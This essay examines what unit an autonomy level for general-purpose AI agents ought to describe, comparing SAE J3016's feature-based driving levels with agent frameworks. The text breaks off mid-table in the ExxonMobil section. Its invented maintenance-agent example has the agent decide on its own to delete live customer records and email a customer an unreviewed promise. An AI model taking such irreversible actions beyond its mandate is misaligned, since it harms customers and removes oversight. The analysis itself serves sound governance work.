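# What should an autonomy level describe? Choosing the unit of classification for general-purpose AI agents

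## One agent, many kinds of work

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools to reach a goal. Unlike a chatbot, which replies to a question and stops, an agent works in a loop. It plans a step, takes it, looks at the result and plans again until the work is done or it needs a person's input. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, illustrates the loop with receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and vendor, categorizes the expense and submits it through the employer's system.

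An autonomy level grades how much of an agent's work goes ahead without a person. General-purpose agents are awkward to grade because one agent may read reports, write software, send letters and delete data within an hour, under different rules for each. It is then unclear what the grade applies to.

### The parts of an agent

Five parts settle what an agent does in practice.

- The model does the planning and reasoning. Its abilities come from its developer's training.
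- The instructions set the agent's role and its rules. An employer might tell an expenses agent to flag every claim above a hundred dollars.
- The tools connect the model to other systems, such as an email account, a database or a command line (a text window for giving a computer commands). Without tools, Claude can read a receipt but cannot file it.
- The permissions fix which operations the agent may carry out with those tools, and which of them need a person's approval first.
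- The environment is where the agent runs and what it can reach from there. A laptop inside a company network gives the same agent different data, and different stakes, than a personal phone.

Published lists divide an agent into different parts. Anthropic lists four and groups instructions and guardrails together as the "harness". The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists more parts, including memory and logging, and puts controls under a separate heading that covers access limits, guardrails and human approvals. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) places the approval checkpoints in the software around the model. A company can therefore make its agent more or less autonomous without changing the model.

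Developers also disagree on what "agent" means. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, in which models direct their own processes and tool use. OpenAI's definition requires independence, so an assistant that waits for approval before every step arguably falls outside it.

### What an autonomy level is for

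SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), the standard known as J3016, gives four reasons for grading driving automation: to clarify the human driver's role, to settle which systems a law covers, to give engineers a framework for specifications, and to save time and prevent confusion when people discuss the subject. The levels apply to the driving feature in use, not to the car (SAE International, 2021, the current edition). For AI agents, four uses of autonomy levels matter most.

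Users can learn their role from an autonomy level. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure what an agent could do and what they were supposed to do. Some misunderstood when they had to take over, and some hesitated to give instructions because they could not tell how far the agent would go.

An autonomy level can also determine how much oversight a system needs. Under the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, oversight of a high-risk AI system must be commensurate with its risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The article contains no scale of levels, and its wording suggests that each system has a single level.

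Another use of autonomy levels is to assign responsibility. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for organisations that adopt agents, calls for every deployment to have named people who define the agent's role, grant its authority, accept the risk, supervise consequential events and approve changes. A level helps to divide these duties, because a person who approves each payment is responsible for something different from a person who only sets the spending limit.

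Buyers and researchers also use levels to compare products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, records 45 fields of information for each of 30 agent products, including its autonomy level. It uses the five-level scale that Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) proposed in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which names the user's role at each level: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. According to the AI Agent Index website, chat agents sit at Levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at Levels 4 to 5. Enterprise agents sit at Levels 1 to 2 during design and Levels 3 to 5 once deployed. For products that let customers build agents, Staufer and colleagues assessed the most capable version that a user could readily configure, so the listed level may be well above that of the agent a given customer runs.

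A single autonomy level may not serve both a buyer, who wants one figure for each product, and an engineer on duty, who wants to know about the agent's next action.

### Autonomy, capability and tools

Autonomy here means the extent to which an agent's design or permissions let it act without human involvement, while capability means what it can do, whether or not it is permitted to. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent with excellent benchmark results still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. The World Economic Forum reports that organisations can increasingly describe what an agent can do but often have no consistent way to decide what it is authorised to do in a particular workflow.

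An agent's range of tools is also separate from its autonomy. Feng and colleagues describe a highly autonomous agent whose only tool is a calculator. It runs in the background of an application, processing large volumes of sums without supervision. IMDA and the World Economic Forum both distinguish autonomy from what an agent is permitted to do, which IMDA calls its "action-space" and the Forum calls its "authority".

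IMDA's own notion of autonomy is slightly wider than the one adopted here, because it includes how much the instructions leave to the agent's judgement as well as human involvement. An agent that follows a fixed procedure overnight, with nobody to watch it or answer its questions, works without human involvement but has little to decide. Human involvement is the better basis for levels meant to help people understand their role. However, the overnight agent may then get the same level as an agent that invents its own plan, although the second is much harder to predict.

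### A working scale

The invented examples use a scale of five steps.

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| W0 | A person does the work. |
| W1 | The agent advises, and a person acts. |
| W2 | The agent acts after a person approves. |
| W3 | The agent acts within preset limits, and a person supervises. |
| W4 | The agent acts alone. |

This scale is only for these examples and is not meant to replace any published one. Levels from published frameworks always appear with the framework's name, because the same number can mean different things on different scales. For example, at Level 2 of Feng and colleagues' scale, the user and agent plan and work side by side, while at W2 the agent prepares an action and waits.

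### The running example

The following case is invented. A company sells software by subscription, and some customers report that they cannot log in. An engineer hands the problem to a software-maintenance agent. In one session, which means one continuous run from the first instruction to the end, the agent does six things:

- (a) it reads internal error reports;
- (b) it edits code on a separate branch, a working copy that customers do not use;
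- (c) it runs tests in an isolated environment, cut off from the live service;
- (d) it merges a change to the login code, which puts the change into the main version;
- (e) it emails a customer an apology;
- (f) it deletes customer records from the live database, on the view that they are duplicates which the fault created.

One command-line tool serves (b), (c) and (f). The agent uses it both to correct a line of code and to delete a customer's data. The engineer can discard a bad edit on a branch, but she cannot recall a sent email, and she can restore deleted records only if someone kept a backup.

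Six kinds of thing in this story could carry an autonomy level.

| Unit | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The AI system itself, wherever it runs | The maintenance agent as a product |
| Deployment | An agent with the model, instructions, tools, permissions, users and environment that an organisation has set up for a purpose | This company's installation, with access to its code and its live database |
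| Workflow | A recurring sequence of tasks that serves one business purpose | Handling a fault, from the first report to the clean-up |
| Task | A piece of work with its own goal and its own test of completion | Repairing the login fault |
| Tool | An interface through which the agent acts | The command line |
| Action | One operation on the environment | Deleting the records |

The table is ordered only roughly from large to small, because a tool is not part of a task; the agent uses the command line for both the repair and the deletion. An action can also be smaller than the example suggests, since editing code usually takes many separate operations. For simplicity, each of (a) to (f) counts as one action.

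Suppose the company adds one rule, that an engineer must approve every deletion of live data, and changes nothing else. If levels belong to actions, the level of (f) may have changed and the other five have not. If they belong to tools, the command line is now under two sets of rules, because the new rule does not apply to (b) or (c). If the level belongs to the agent, it depends on how the parts are combined. It may stay the same if it is set by the agent's most autonomous action, but may drop if it is set by the most restricted one. These answers differ because they use different units or different rules for combining them, not because they assume different facts about the agent. The agent has no definite level until the company chooses a unit and, where needed, a rule for combining units.

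IMDA describes a real deployment at Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company that runs one agent on all of its internal IT requests. Before launch, Dayos scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step.

- For password resets and similar requests, 60% of the total, the agent proposes a solution and the employee who asked confirms it or objects. No engineer takes part, though a reviewer audits a selection biweekly.
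- For harder faults such as failed connections between systems, 30% of the total, the agent writes a diagnosis and a proposed fix, and an engineer must sign off before anything runs.
- Production deployments and security changes, the remaining 10%, are off limits to the agent.

The figures come from Dayos. Any single level for its agent would be wrong for much of the agent's work, and an average would not describe any of it. Dayos calls the 60% of work fully automated, but an employee confirms each result, so whether a human is involved depends on which people are counted.

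Dayos attaches its rules to types of request, which are close to tasks. Anthropic uses more than one unit. In its general-purpose applications, users can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". For example, they can let the agent read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, Plan Mode lets users approve a whole plan before work begins.

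### Four tests for a unit

Every candidate unit has to pass the same four tests.

*Can people identify its boundaries?* Two engineers who read the session record should agree on where the unit begins and ends. They will agree on when the apology went out, but may well disagree on whether the repair and the merge were one task or two.

One test of a unit of classification is whether a single autonomy level applies throughout it. If a person must approve one part of the unit but not another, a single level misdescribes at least one of those parts.

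The company has to be able to declare the level before the work starts, and an outsider has to be able to check that declaration against the permissions and the logs. This check is limited because a declared level can be correct even when the oversight has failed. The driving standard, J3016, defines a role by what the design expects of a person, so a driver who stops watching the road is still the driver. Likewise, an engineer who approves deletions without reading them is still the approver. Outsiders also have little to check against at present. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index.

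One test of an autonomy level is whether a person who reads it knows what to do. "Highly autonomous" on a product page does not help the engineer in the example decide whether she can leave her desk. "Wait for my approval before deleting anything" does, but she can keep track of only so many such instructions. Anthropic observes that users sometimes tune out approval requests when a task takes dozens of actions.

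## How SAE J3016 classifies features and not vehicles

SAE International first issued J3016 in January 2014. The current edition, which SAE International (2021) wrote jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), dates from April 2021. A further revision began in August 2023 but has not been published. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), an interview about the current edition, describes a wish to keep J3016 at a high "Constitution" level while other SAE task forces write more specific definitions consistent with it. *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, a review article by Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), covers the standard's evolution, the criticism it has drawn and its possible future.

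### The six levels

The levels describe how a person and a system divide one job, which SAE International calls the dynamic driving task. This task is the moment-to-moment work of driving in traffic: steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. It excludes choosing a destination and deciding when to travel.

The levels also depend on what happens when the system fails or the vehicle leaves the conditions the system is designed for. Either a person resumes driving, or a person or the system brings the vehicle to a stable stop, which SAE International calls a minimal risk condition.

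| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who takes over on failure | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | Driver and system, one function each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: Conditional automation | System | System | A user who stays ready to drive | Limited |
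| 4: High automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: Full automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The largest change for the person comes between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, she must watch the road constantly, even though the system steers and brakes. At Level 3, she may stop watching, but she has to take over when the system issues a request to intervene or when something on the vehicle obviously breaks. From Level 4 on, she can ignore such a request and the system will bring the vehicle to a safe stop.

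### One car, several levels

SAE International assigns these levels to features. A feature is what a driving automation system does at one level within one operational design domain, the conditions its manufacturer designed it for, such as road type, speed and weather. The level and the domain together form a usage specification, for example "Level 3, in heavy traffic on freeways with controlled access". Each feature has only one domain, but that domain may have many variables, and the feature works as designed only while every variable is within its limits.

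SAE International illustrates the unit with a single car that has four features:

- a Level 1 cruise control that keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead;
- a Level 2 highway assistant;
- a Level 3 feature for freeway traffic jams;
- a Level 4 parking feature.

The driver can also switch everything off and drive at Level 0. All four features may share much of the same hardware and software, but to the user they engage one after another.

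On a trip to the city, the owner might drive to the freeway herself and then switch on the highway assistant, which still requires her to watch the road. In a traffic jam, she can engage the Level 3 feature and look away until the traffic clears. At the car park, she gets out and the car parks itself. Her role changes several times during the trip, although the car is the same. If the manufacturer called it a "Level 4 car" because of the parking feature, she might conclude that she could sleep on the highway. Calling it a "Level 1 car" would also be wrong, because it can park without her.

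*Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, gives a similar reason for classifying features instead of vehicles. A vehicle's features may not always be engaged, or even available, so a level for the whole vehicle would often describe automation that is not in use.

The 2021 edition distinguishes between features that perform a single manoeuvre (such as parking or overtaking), features that cover part of a trip and features that drive complete trips. Each is one unit because the division of roles and the domain stay the same throughout. Copying J3016 would therefore not by itself settle whether the right unit for AI agents is an action, a task or a workflow. Any of these could work like a feature if one role and one set of conditions applied from beginning to end.

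### Rules that protect the unit

The manufacturer assigns a feature's level based on what it designed the feature to do. According to SAE International, no practical set of tests could conclusively establish that level. A Level 5 feature remains Level 5 even if it encounters a single road it cannot handle. A Level 4 feature on a test vehicle is still Level 4 when a test driver supervises it from behind the wheel, because the finished product will not need that supervision.

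The manufacturer still cannot choose any level it likes. A feature that occasionally relies on a remote person to take over does not meet the definition of Level 4, and outsiders can point that out. But they cannot infer from the level alone that the feature is unsafe. *Driving Automation Definitions* says that a developer who states a level and a domain "makes a promise to the public" about what the feature can do.

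AI agents should be easier to check than cars in this respect, because an auditor can look at an agent's permission settings and logs, and no record of a car's design intent is as simple. But the auditor learns only what the company permits, and a company can permit far more than the agent's developer would recommend.

A feature has exactly one level. It cannot be both Level 3 and Level 4, because either it can always reach a safe stop by itself or it relies on a person at least sometimes. It also cannot be Level 2.5 or a "partial" Level 4, since such labels would blur who is supposed to do what. If someone treated the whole maintenance agent as one feature, requiring approval only for deletions would put all of its work at W2, because the agent would rely on a person at least sometimes. Reading error reports would then have the same level as deleting customer records, although nobody approves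 the reading. J3016 avoids this problem by letting the manufacturer define several features instead of averaging their levels.

The level numbers are also names, not a ranking. SAE International does not regard Level 4 as better or more advanced than Level 2, or as a later stage of development. AI frameworks often do treat levels as stages. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025), a research roadmap, labels successive levels of coding agent "SE 3.0" and "SE 4.0", like product versions. Lassiter and Bent describe a scheme by Morris and colleagues (2023) in which higher levels of autonomy become achievable as AI grows more capable. Readers of such a scale can easily see a low level as a shortcoming, when it may reflect a company's sensible decision to keep a person involved.

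SAE International also advises against the phrase "autonomous vehicle" because the driving is automated, not the vehicle. Its recommended wording distinguishes a vehicle equipped with a Level 3 system, for example, from a vehicle that a Level 3 system is operating at the time.

Most of these rules were already in the 2018 edition, but one passage there based the level on "the driving automation system" and had the manufacturer set a level for that system. In the 2021 edition, SAE International changed both statements to refer to the feature. The change made the passage consistent with the rest of the standard, and it suggests that even the committee found it easy to refer to the system when it meant a feature within it.

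### Two axes in one scale

A person's role is separate from the conditions of use. A manufacturer could design a cruise control for high speeds, low speeds, or both without changing the driver's role. SAE International acknowledges that for simplicity its taxonomy "collapses these two axes into a single set of levels". Levels 0 to 4 differ in what the person does, and Level 5 differs from Level 4 only in its conditions of use.

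A higher level can be technically easier to reach than a lower one. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades because barriers keep out other traffic and the route never changes. A Level 3 feature on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, is much harder to build. SAE International therefore requires both the level and the domain to describe any feature from Level 1 to Level 4 accurately.

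The same applies to agents, perhaps more strongly. An agent at W4 might run tests in an isolated environment or administer a company's live database, where it could do more harm at the same level. Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from the operational environment because they hold that a developer can consider autonomy independently. This avoids SAE's compromise at Level 5, but their levels therefore don't specify where an agent may work. The working scale also makes a compromise at W3, where "preset limits" describes a domain as much as a role.

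### Five conditions for a workable feature

Several researchers have applied J3016 to software. Lassiter and Bent list Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's (2025) adaptation to AI agents. *Agentic Software Engineering* compares Level 3 cars with agents that turn a technical goal into a plan of code changes, the level that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex aim for. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) adapts the levels to a company's information systems and calls the transposition "not mechanical".

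SAE J3016's level numbers are easier to apply to AI agents than its unit of classification, the feature. Classifying by feature works for cars because driving happens to meet five conditions that SAE International does not list but its definitions depend on: one shared task, discrete engagement, one feature at a time, a bounded domain, and a manufacturer who declares the level. The maintenance agent meets some of these conditions better than others.

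#### One shared task

Cruise control and a driverless taxi can appear on one scale because both perform parts of the dynamic driving task. That task has a fixed list of subtasks, so an engineer can compare the two by asking which ones a person still has to do.

The maintenance agent has no such list. Reading error reports, editing code and writing an apology share no subtask like steering or watching the road. They share a more abstract structure, in which someone decides on an action, someone carries it out, and someone may check it. The working scale divides those roles, so it fits all six actions, but it cannot show how much of the actual work the person does.

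The fixed list also lets SAE International distinguish driving from giving directions. When road works block a Level 4 vehicle, a remote assistant can send it a new path, and the vehicle remains at Level 4 because the assistant has not driven it. If the engineer tells the maintenance agent which customer records are duplicates, she may have given it a direction or done the hardest part of the deletion herself. Without an agreed list of subtasks, no one can settle which.

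A further difficulty is that J3016 leaves the choice of destination to the user, outside the driving task. The engineer asked for a working login, and the agent decided on its own that this required deleting records, which is closer to choosing a destination than to steering. The condition of a shared task is therefore not met, and the company cannot fix this with better settings, because the reason for having a general-purpose agent is to do varied work.

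#### Discrete engagement

A driver switches a feature on, and at any moment it is either engaged or not. Level 3 and Level 4 features can also be engaged only within their domain. The person can therefore know, at least in principle, what her role is.

The engineer starts the maintenance agent once. After that, nothing signals when the agent moves from editing a branch (b) to deleting customer records (f), because it does both through the same command line. The company can add a signal by making the agent stop and ask before every deletion. Discrete engagement is therefore missing by default, but an organisation can build it in for any action it can specify in advance.

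Above Level 0, J3016 applies only to sustained operation, which is a second reason its features have clear beginnings and ends. Automatic emergency braking has no level of its own, because it intervenes only for a moment and does not change the driver's role. A scheme for agents cannot leave out brief actions, because deleting the records may take a second and still be the most consequential action in the session.

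#### One feature at a time

A car follows one path through traffic, and the person inside has one role at any moment: driver, standby driver or passenger. Features can overlap slightly. One of SAE's example vehicles has separate Level 1 features for cruise control and lane centring, which a driver could presumably use together. Both would still act on the same car, and the driver would still have to watch the road.

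In the example, the agent performs (a) to (f) in sequence, so the condition holds. But the software does not require that sequence. The agent could prepare the apology to the customer while a long test runs in the isolated environment. If tests are at W4 and emails at W2, the engineer has no role in the test but must approve the email, both at the same time. A statement of "the current level" would then be incomplete. The company could make the agent do one thing at a time, but it would lose some of the speed it wanted.

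#### A bounded domain

The isolated test environment in (c) is the closest thing in the example to an airport shuttle's track, because its limits are technical and the agent cannot leave it by misjudging a situation. Reading internal reports (a) and editing a separate branch (b) can have similarly firm limits. The company can also confine the merge (d) to the login code, although a mistake there affects every customer who tries to log in.

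The company can limit whom the agent emails more easily than what it promises them. The deletion in (f) must be limited to true duplicates. A permission system can check which database a command affects, but it usually cannot determine whether two similar records belong to one customer or two. A car has a comparable problem if its domain excludes ice but its sensors cannot detect it. J3016 expects Level 3 and Level 4 features to monitor and enforce their own limits, and the agent cannot reliably do this for (f).

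A system also needs a safe way to stop when it reaches the edge of its domain. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* replaces the driving domain with the range within which a policy is valid, and the safe stop with rollback to a stable state. At Level 3 of that model, the system escalates to people when it reaches the edge of this range. At Level 4, it may also perform highly critical acts, within a bounded domain and subject to a rule on reversibility.

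This translation works for the merge, which an engineer can reverse in the code, although that doesn't undo the time customers spent locked out. It fails for the apology, and for the deletion if there is no backup. A car that has lost its sensors is usually safer stopped at the roadside, but stopping an agent halfway through a deletion doesn't restore the records it has already deleted.

The bounded-domain condition holds for (a), (b) and (c), holds with reservations for (d), and fails for (e) and (f) unless the company adds a person or a further restriction. This is awkward because the actions that most need an accurate level have the conditions that are hardest to specify.

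#### A manufacturer who declares the level

The manufacturer of a driving feature determines its requirements, domain and level, and defines how people should use it. A buyer usually cannot turn a Level 2 feature into a Level 4 feature by changing a setting.

Buyers of agents do something similar whenever they change permissions, and an engineer may be able to loosen or tighten the rules for one session. A developer who declared the agent's level would have to cover configurations the developer has never seen. The company that buys the agent is a better candidate to declare the level, because it decides when a person must approve the agent's actions.

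SAE International, however, expects the manufacturer to base its declaration on knowledge of the feature's design, development and testing. An organisation that deploys an agent may know exactly what permissions it has granted and still have little idea how the model behaves when a database contains unusual records. The condition can hold for agents if that organisation declares the level, but the declaration then gives more information about what the agent may do than about whether anyone has good grounds to trust it.

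The failures suggest using units much smaller than "software maintenance". The company could write usage specifications such as "runs tests at W4, in the isolated environment" and "deletes records at W2, in the live database, with a backup from the same day". Each is about as informative as a level and domain for a parking feature. They do not give the agent a single level, just as the four features do not give the car one.

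### When the feature and the whole coincide

SAE International accepts that a feature and its vehicle effectively share a classification in one case, when the vehicle is built only for automated driving. An example is a campus shuttle that picks up passengers along a set route. The shuttle is designed to operate without a driver on every trip within its domain, and it may have no steering wheel or pedals. A technician might drive it temporarily after a breakdown or in the depot, but that does not change its class. A car that offers complete trips both with and without a driver is in a separate category, and its level still depends on which feature is engaged.

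In the 2018 edition, SAE International limited this exception to vehicles at Levels 4 and 5 "after considerable debate". The 2021 edition also allows Level 3, provided that a person elsewhere can receive the vehicle's requests for help, notice evident failures and drive it remotely. A vehicle with no driver's seat may therefore still need a remote driver.

Some single-purpose agents are natural counterparts. For example, an agent might have only one tool, which runs tests in the isolated environment without anyone approving the individual runs. It has one kind of work, one domain and one division of roles, so "W4, isolated test environment" describes both the function and the agent. The same reasoning applies to the background calculator that Feng and colleagues imagine.

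Having one purpose is not enough, though. The maintenance agent also has one purpose, to keep the company's software working, and its six actions still call for different human roles. *Agentic Software Engineering* compares its fourth level, where an agent receives a broad mandate such as "ensure the reliability of the payment service", to a Level 4 car that drives itself only within a fixed area or in certain weather. Both operate within a boundary, but the human role is the same only if people stay out of every kind of work inside that boundary. The person in the car remains a passenger on every street in the area, whereas an engineer might let the payment agent read logs alone but insist on approving any change to how the service charges customers.

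A true counterpart therefore needs a narrow purpose and the same human role throughout its work, and neither can change later. Turning a shuttle without pedals into an ordinary car would require rebuilding it. But the company could give its test-running agent an email account in a few minutes, and one level would no longer describe the whole agent, even though its name and model were the same.

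## Levels attached to the whole agent or to its deployment

Many published frameworks give one level to a whole agent, or to an agent as one organisation has installed it, even if its work is as varied as the maintenance agent's. Feng and colleagues base the level on the user's role. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023) bases it on how a person and an AI system work together. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, proposes levels that would help courts decide who is liable for harm. The business research company Gartner (2026) ties levels to access rights. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for reviewing agents at ExxonMobil.

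Other frameworks use smaller units. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a study of how much autonomy software developers would allow AI, classifies each developer's answers task by task. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, assigns levels to single actions. An older model by Parasuraman and colleagues (2000) grades several types of function separately. That model refined a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026).

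| Framework | What the level describes | What would change it | Who assigns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | An agent with given specifications in a given environment | A new tool, model or environment, or a new role for the user | The developer, with a third party's certificate |
| Morris and colleagues | A way of working with an AI system | A different interface, task or situation | System designers and users |
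| Interface | An agent | Wider functions, less user control or broader access | Courts, insurers and others who assess responsibility |
| Gartner | An agent | New access rights or approval rules | The enterprise that runs the agent |
| Zheng and colleagues | An AI application in its operating environment | A new judgement about risk, or better safeguards | The organisation, in a governance review |
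| *You Shall Not Pass!* | One task, as one developer would delegate it | A different answer from the developer | The researchers, from developers' answers |
| *AI-GRACE* | One action | A change in the approved behaviour or its scope | The organisation that authorises the deployment |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | One type of function within a task | More or less automation of that function | The system's designer |

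Interface and Gartner assign their levels to "agents", but both include access to tools or data in their definitions. That access depends on the installation, so the levels also partly describe the deployment.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues explain their levels with a single agent, changing only the user's role from one level to the next. The agent has the same model and tools and runs on the same computer throughout, and the user always asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

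- At Level 1, she is an operator. She plans the research herself, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when she wants it to.
- At Level 2, she is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, she edits it, and they divide the work. She can take over any part at any time.
- At Level 3, she is a consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work but asks for her expertise and preferences. She can request changes, though she may have no way to take over directly.
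- At Level 4, she is an approver. The agent contacts her only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires her consent. It chooses a format for the final report and asks her to confirm it, whereas at Level 3 it might ask what she wants from the report.
- At Level 5, she is an observer. She can read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch, but she has no other way to influence the work.

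The essay also places products on the scale, based on public releases and demonstrations up to June 2025. Microsoft Copilot is at Level 1, OpenAI's Operator at Level 2, Gemini Deep Research at Level 3 and the coding agent Devin at Level 4. Both examples at Level 5, Voyager and The AI Scientist, are research systems.

Level 4 covers a wide range of arrangements because the user can specify before work starts which actions need her approval. One engineer might list only deletions, while another might list deletions, merges and emails. Both are approvers, so their agents have the same level. A reader can infer from "Level 4" that some actions may need approval, but not which ones.

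### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify these levels. An autonomy certificate would state the maximum level at which an agent can operate, given its technical specifications (such as its model, prompts and tools) and its operating environment. The issuer could be a government agency, a nonprofit organisation or a company.

To get a certificate, a developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The issuer would run private tests. If the agent passed, the developer would store the certificate with the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents could read it.

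The certificate becomes invalid if the specifications or the environment change. For example, a new tool that can manipulate a database creates new situations in which the agent may need approval. Moving an agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard can create new work for the agent and the user to divide. The developer would then have to repeat the procedure, although the issuer could speed up the review of a minor update.

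Under these rules, a certificate covers something much closer to a deployment than to a product. If the company connected the certified maintenance agent to the live database, it could no longer rely on the certificate. However, the listed specifications do not explicitly include permissions. If an engineer removed merges from her approval list, the tools and environment would not change, so the certificate would remain valid even though her role had shrunk, unless it also fixed a minimum list of approvals.

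Certifiers would have little documentation to start from. Staufer and colleagues found that most chat agents rely on their underlying model's documentation. Only two systems in their index, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, had a system card (a developer's report on a system's abilities and safety tests) written specifically for the agent.

### Testing an agent's level

Feng and colleagues also sketch a test they call an assisted evaluation. A tester chooses a set of benchmark tasks and a success threshold, T. In the first round, nobody helps the agent. If it reaches T on all the main tasks, it is at Level 5. Otherwise, the tester repeats the tasks with a user who gives approvals and rejections, as at Level 4. If that is not enough, the user also gives advice, as at Level 3. The user does more in each round until the agent reaches T on every task, and a record of this help determines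 the level. An agent at Level 1 would need five rounds, so the tester can save time by starting at the level she expects.

Suppose an agent passes nine of a test's ten tasks without help, but passes the tenth only if a user approves some of its steps. It did not pass every task alone, so it is at Level 4. The same agent would have been at Level 5 if the tester had left out the tenth task, and at Level 3 if she had added an eleventh that required the user's expert advice.

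The calculation amounts to taking a minimum. If Lᵢ is the highest level at which the agent reaches the threshold on task i, then its overall level is

L = min(L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ).

Adding a task can lower this figure but never raise it, so longer tests tend to give lower levels. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of passing each task unaided, and the results are independent. It has about a 90% chance of reaching Level 5 on a test of ten tasks, but about a 2.5% chance on a test of 369, the size of the computer-use benchmark OSWorld. Feng and colleagues limit the requirement to "main" tasks, which would help, but they do not define which tasks are main. Raising T can also lower the level without any change to the agent.

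A Level 4 agent may not be safer than a Level 5 agent. Feng and colleagues make this point themselves by comparing an agent that can earn money on its own with one that first needs a user's simple approval. They consider the two similarly risky.

The more serious problem is that the test measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, while autonomy is defined by how much human involvement the agent is designed to require. If the maintenance agent deletes records without asking and often picks the wrong ones, it fails the unaided round and cannot be at Level 5, even though no person is involved in its deletions. Its poor performance therefore lowers its autonomy level, although Feng and colleagues set out to keep capability and autonomy separate.

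*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) explicitly defines an agent's autonomy level by capability, as the highest task complexity at which its success rate exceeds a chosen threshold. If the tester adds a harder task and the agent fails it, its level stays the same, whereas the assisted evaluation would lower it. The two tests could therefore give one agent different levels from the same results, and neither would show whether anyone has authorised it to delete a customer's data.

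### Interaction, liability and access rights

Morris and colleagues define six autonomy levels, from Level 0, where a person does everything without AI, to Level 5, where the AI is fully autonomous. At Levels 1 to 4, the AI serves in turn as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator and an expert. These names are easy to confuse with those of Feng and colleagues, who use "consultant" for the user's role.

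These levels describe a way of using AI, so most of the examples are activities, such as revising a text with a grammar checker or training for chess against a program. Morris and colleagues link higher levels to greater capability, but do not think people should always choose the highest level available. Someone teaching a new driver, for example, might want a car without automation even after fully self-driving cars become common. Morris and colleagues also say an organisation could deploy an advanced system at different autonomy levels in different circumstances. On this view, a single level would not fully describe the system, even if its capabilities never changed.

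Interface uses levels for a more specific purpose. Its brief places agents on a five-level scale according to three criteria: how broad their functions are, who controls when and how they act, and how much access they have to outside tools and environments. The aim is to connect liability with control. A court that asks whether someone took reasonable care could use the level to judge what that person was able to prevent. As a rule of thumb, liability would lie mostly with users at Levels 1 to 3 and move away from them at Levels 4 and 5. (The brief's summary has the shift begin at Level 3, so an agent at that level is a borderline case.)

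Users would keep some responsibility at Level 5. Interface warns that they might otherwise deploy very autonomous agents carelessly, assuming the developer would pay for any damage. It also acknowledges that researchers still lack a good way to measure the levels.

The brief takes its principle from the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 but applies it less precisely to agents. As Interface describes the Act, the person in charge of a vehicle is protected from criminal liability while it is in self-driving mode. That protection depends on what the car is doing at the time, whereas a level for a whole agent stays the same whatever the agent is doing. Suppose the maintenance agent deletes the wrong records after the engineer approves the deletion, and also emails a customer a false promise that nobody saw beforehand. The engineer had more control over the deletion than over the email, but the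 agent's level is the same in both cases. Interface does suggest that prompts and override features could shift responsibility back to the user, which is a step towards judging each event separately.

Gartner's four levels are the easiest to check, because each comes with specific access rights.

- Level 1, observe: the agent can only read defined data sources, and only the person who made the request sees its output.
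- Level 2, advise: it also drafts and recommends, but it still cannot write to any system. People review its output and carry out the actions themselves.
- Level 3, act with approval: it can write data, send messages or change configurations, but only after a person approves each action.
- Level 4, act autonomously: it acts within defined guardrails, and people review exceptions, logs and overall results.

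Without predicting how an agent will behave, an auditor can confirm that it has no write access at the first two levels. Gartner recommends heavier controls at each successive level, ending with continuous monitoring, rapid rollback and automatic circuit breakers. It predicts that 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents by 2027 because of governance gaps that they discover only after incidents, but the announcement gives no supporting data.

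Gartner mainly argues that enterprises should not apply the same controls to every agent. Doing so restricts simple agents too much and autonomous agents too little. But the same problem can occur within a single agent. At Level 3, the engineer must approve every branch edit and every deletion, and Gartner warns that people who face too many approvals stop reviewing them properly. At Level 4, she doesn't have to approve individual actions. Requiring approval only for deletions fits neither level well, although it may be the most sensible choice for the company.

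### Capability and permission at ExxonMobil

Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil give each AI application a capability level (C1 to C5), which describes what it can do, and an allowed level (A1 to A5), which describes what the organisation permits it to do. They compare this to employment, where a person may be fully able to do a job and still need a manager's approval.

| | Capability (C) | Permission (A) |
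|---|---|---|
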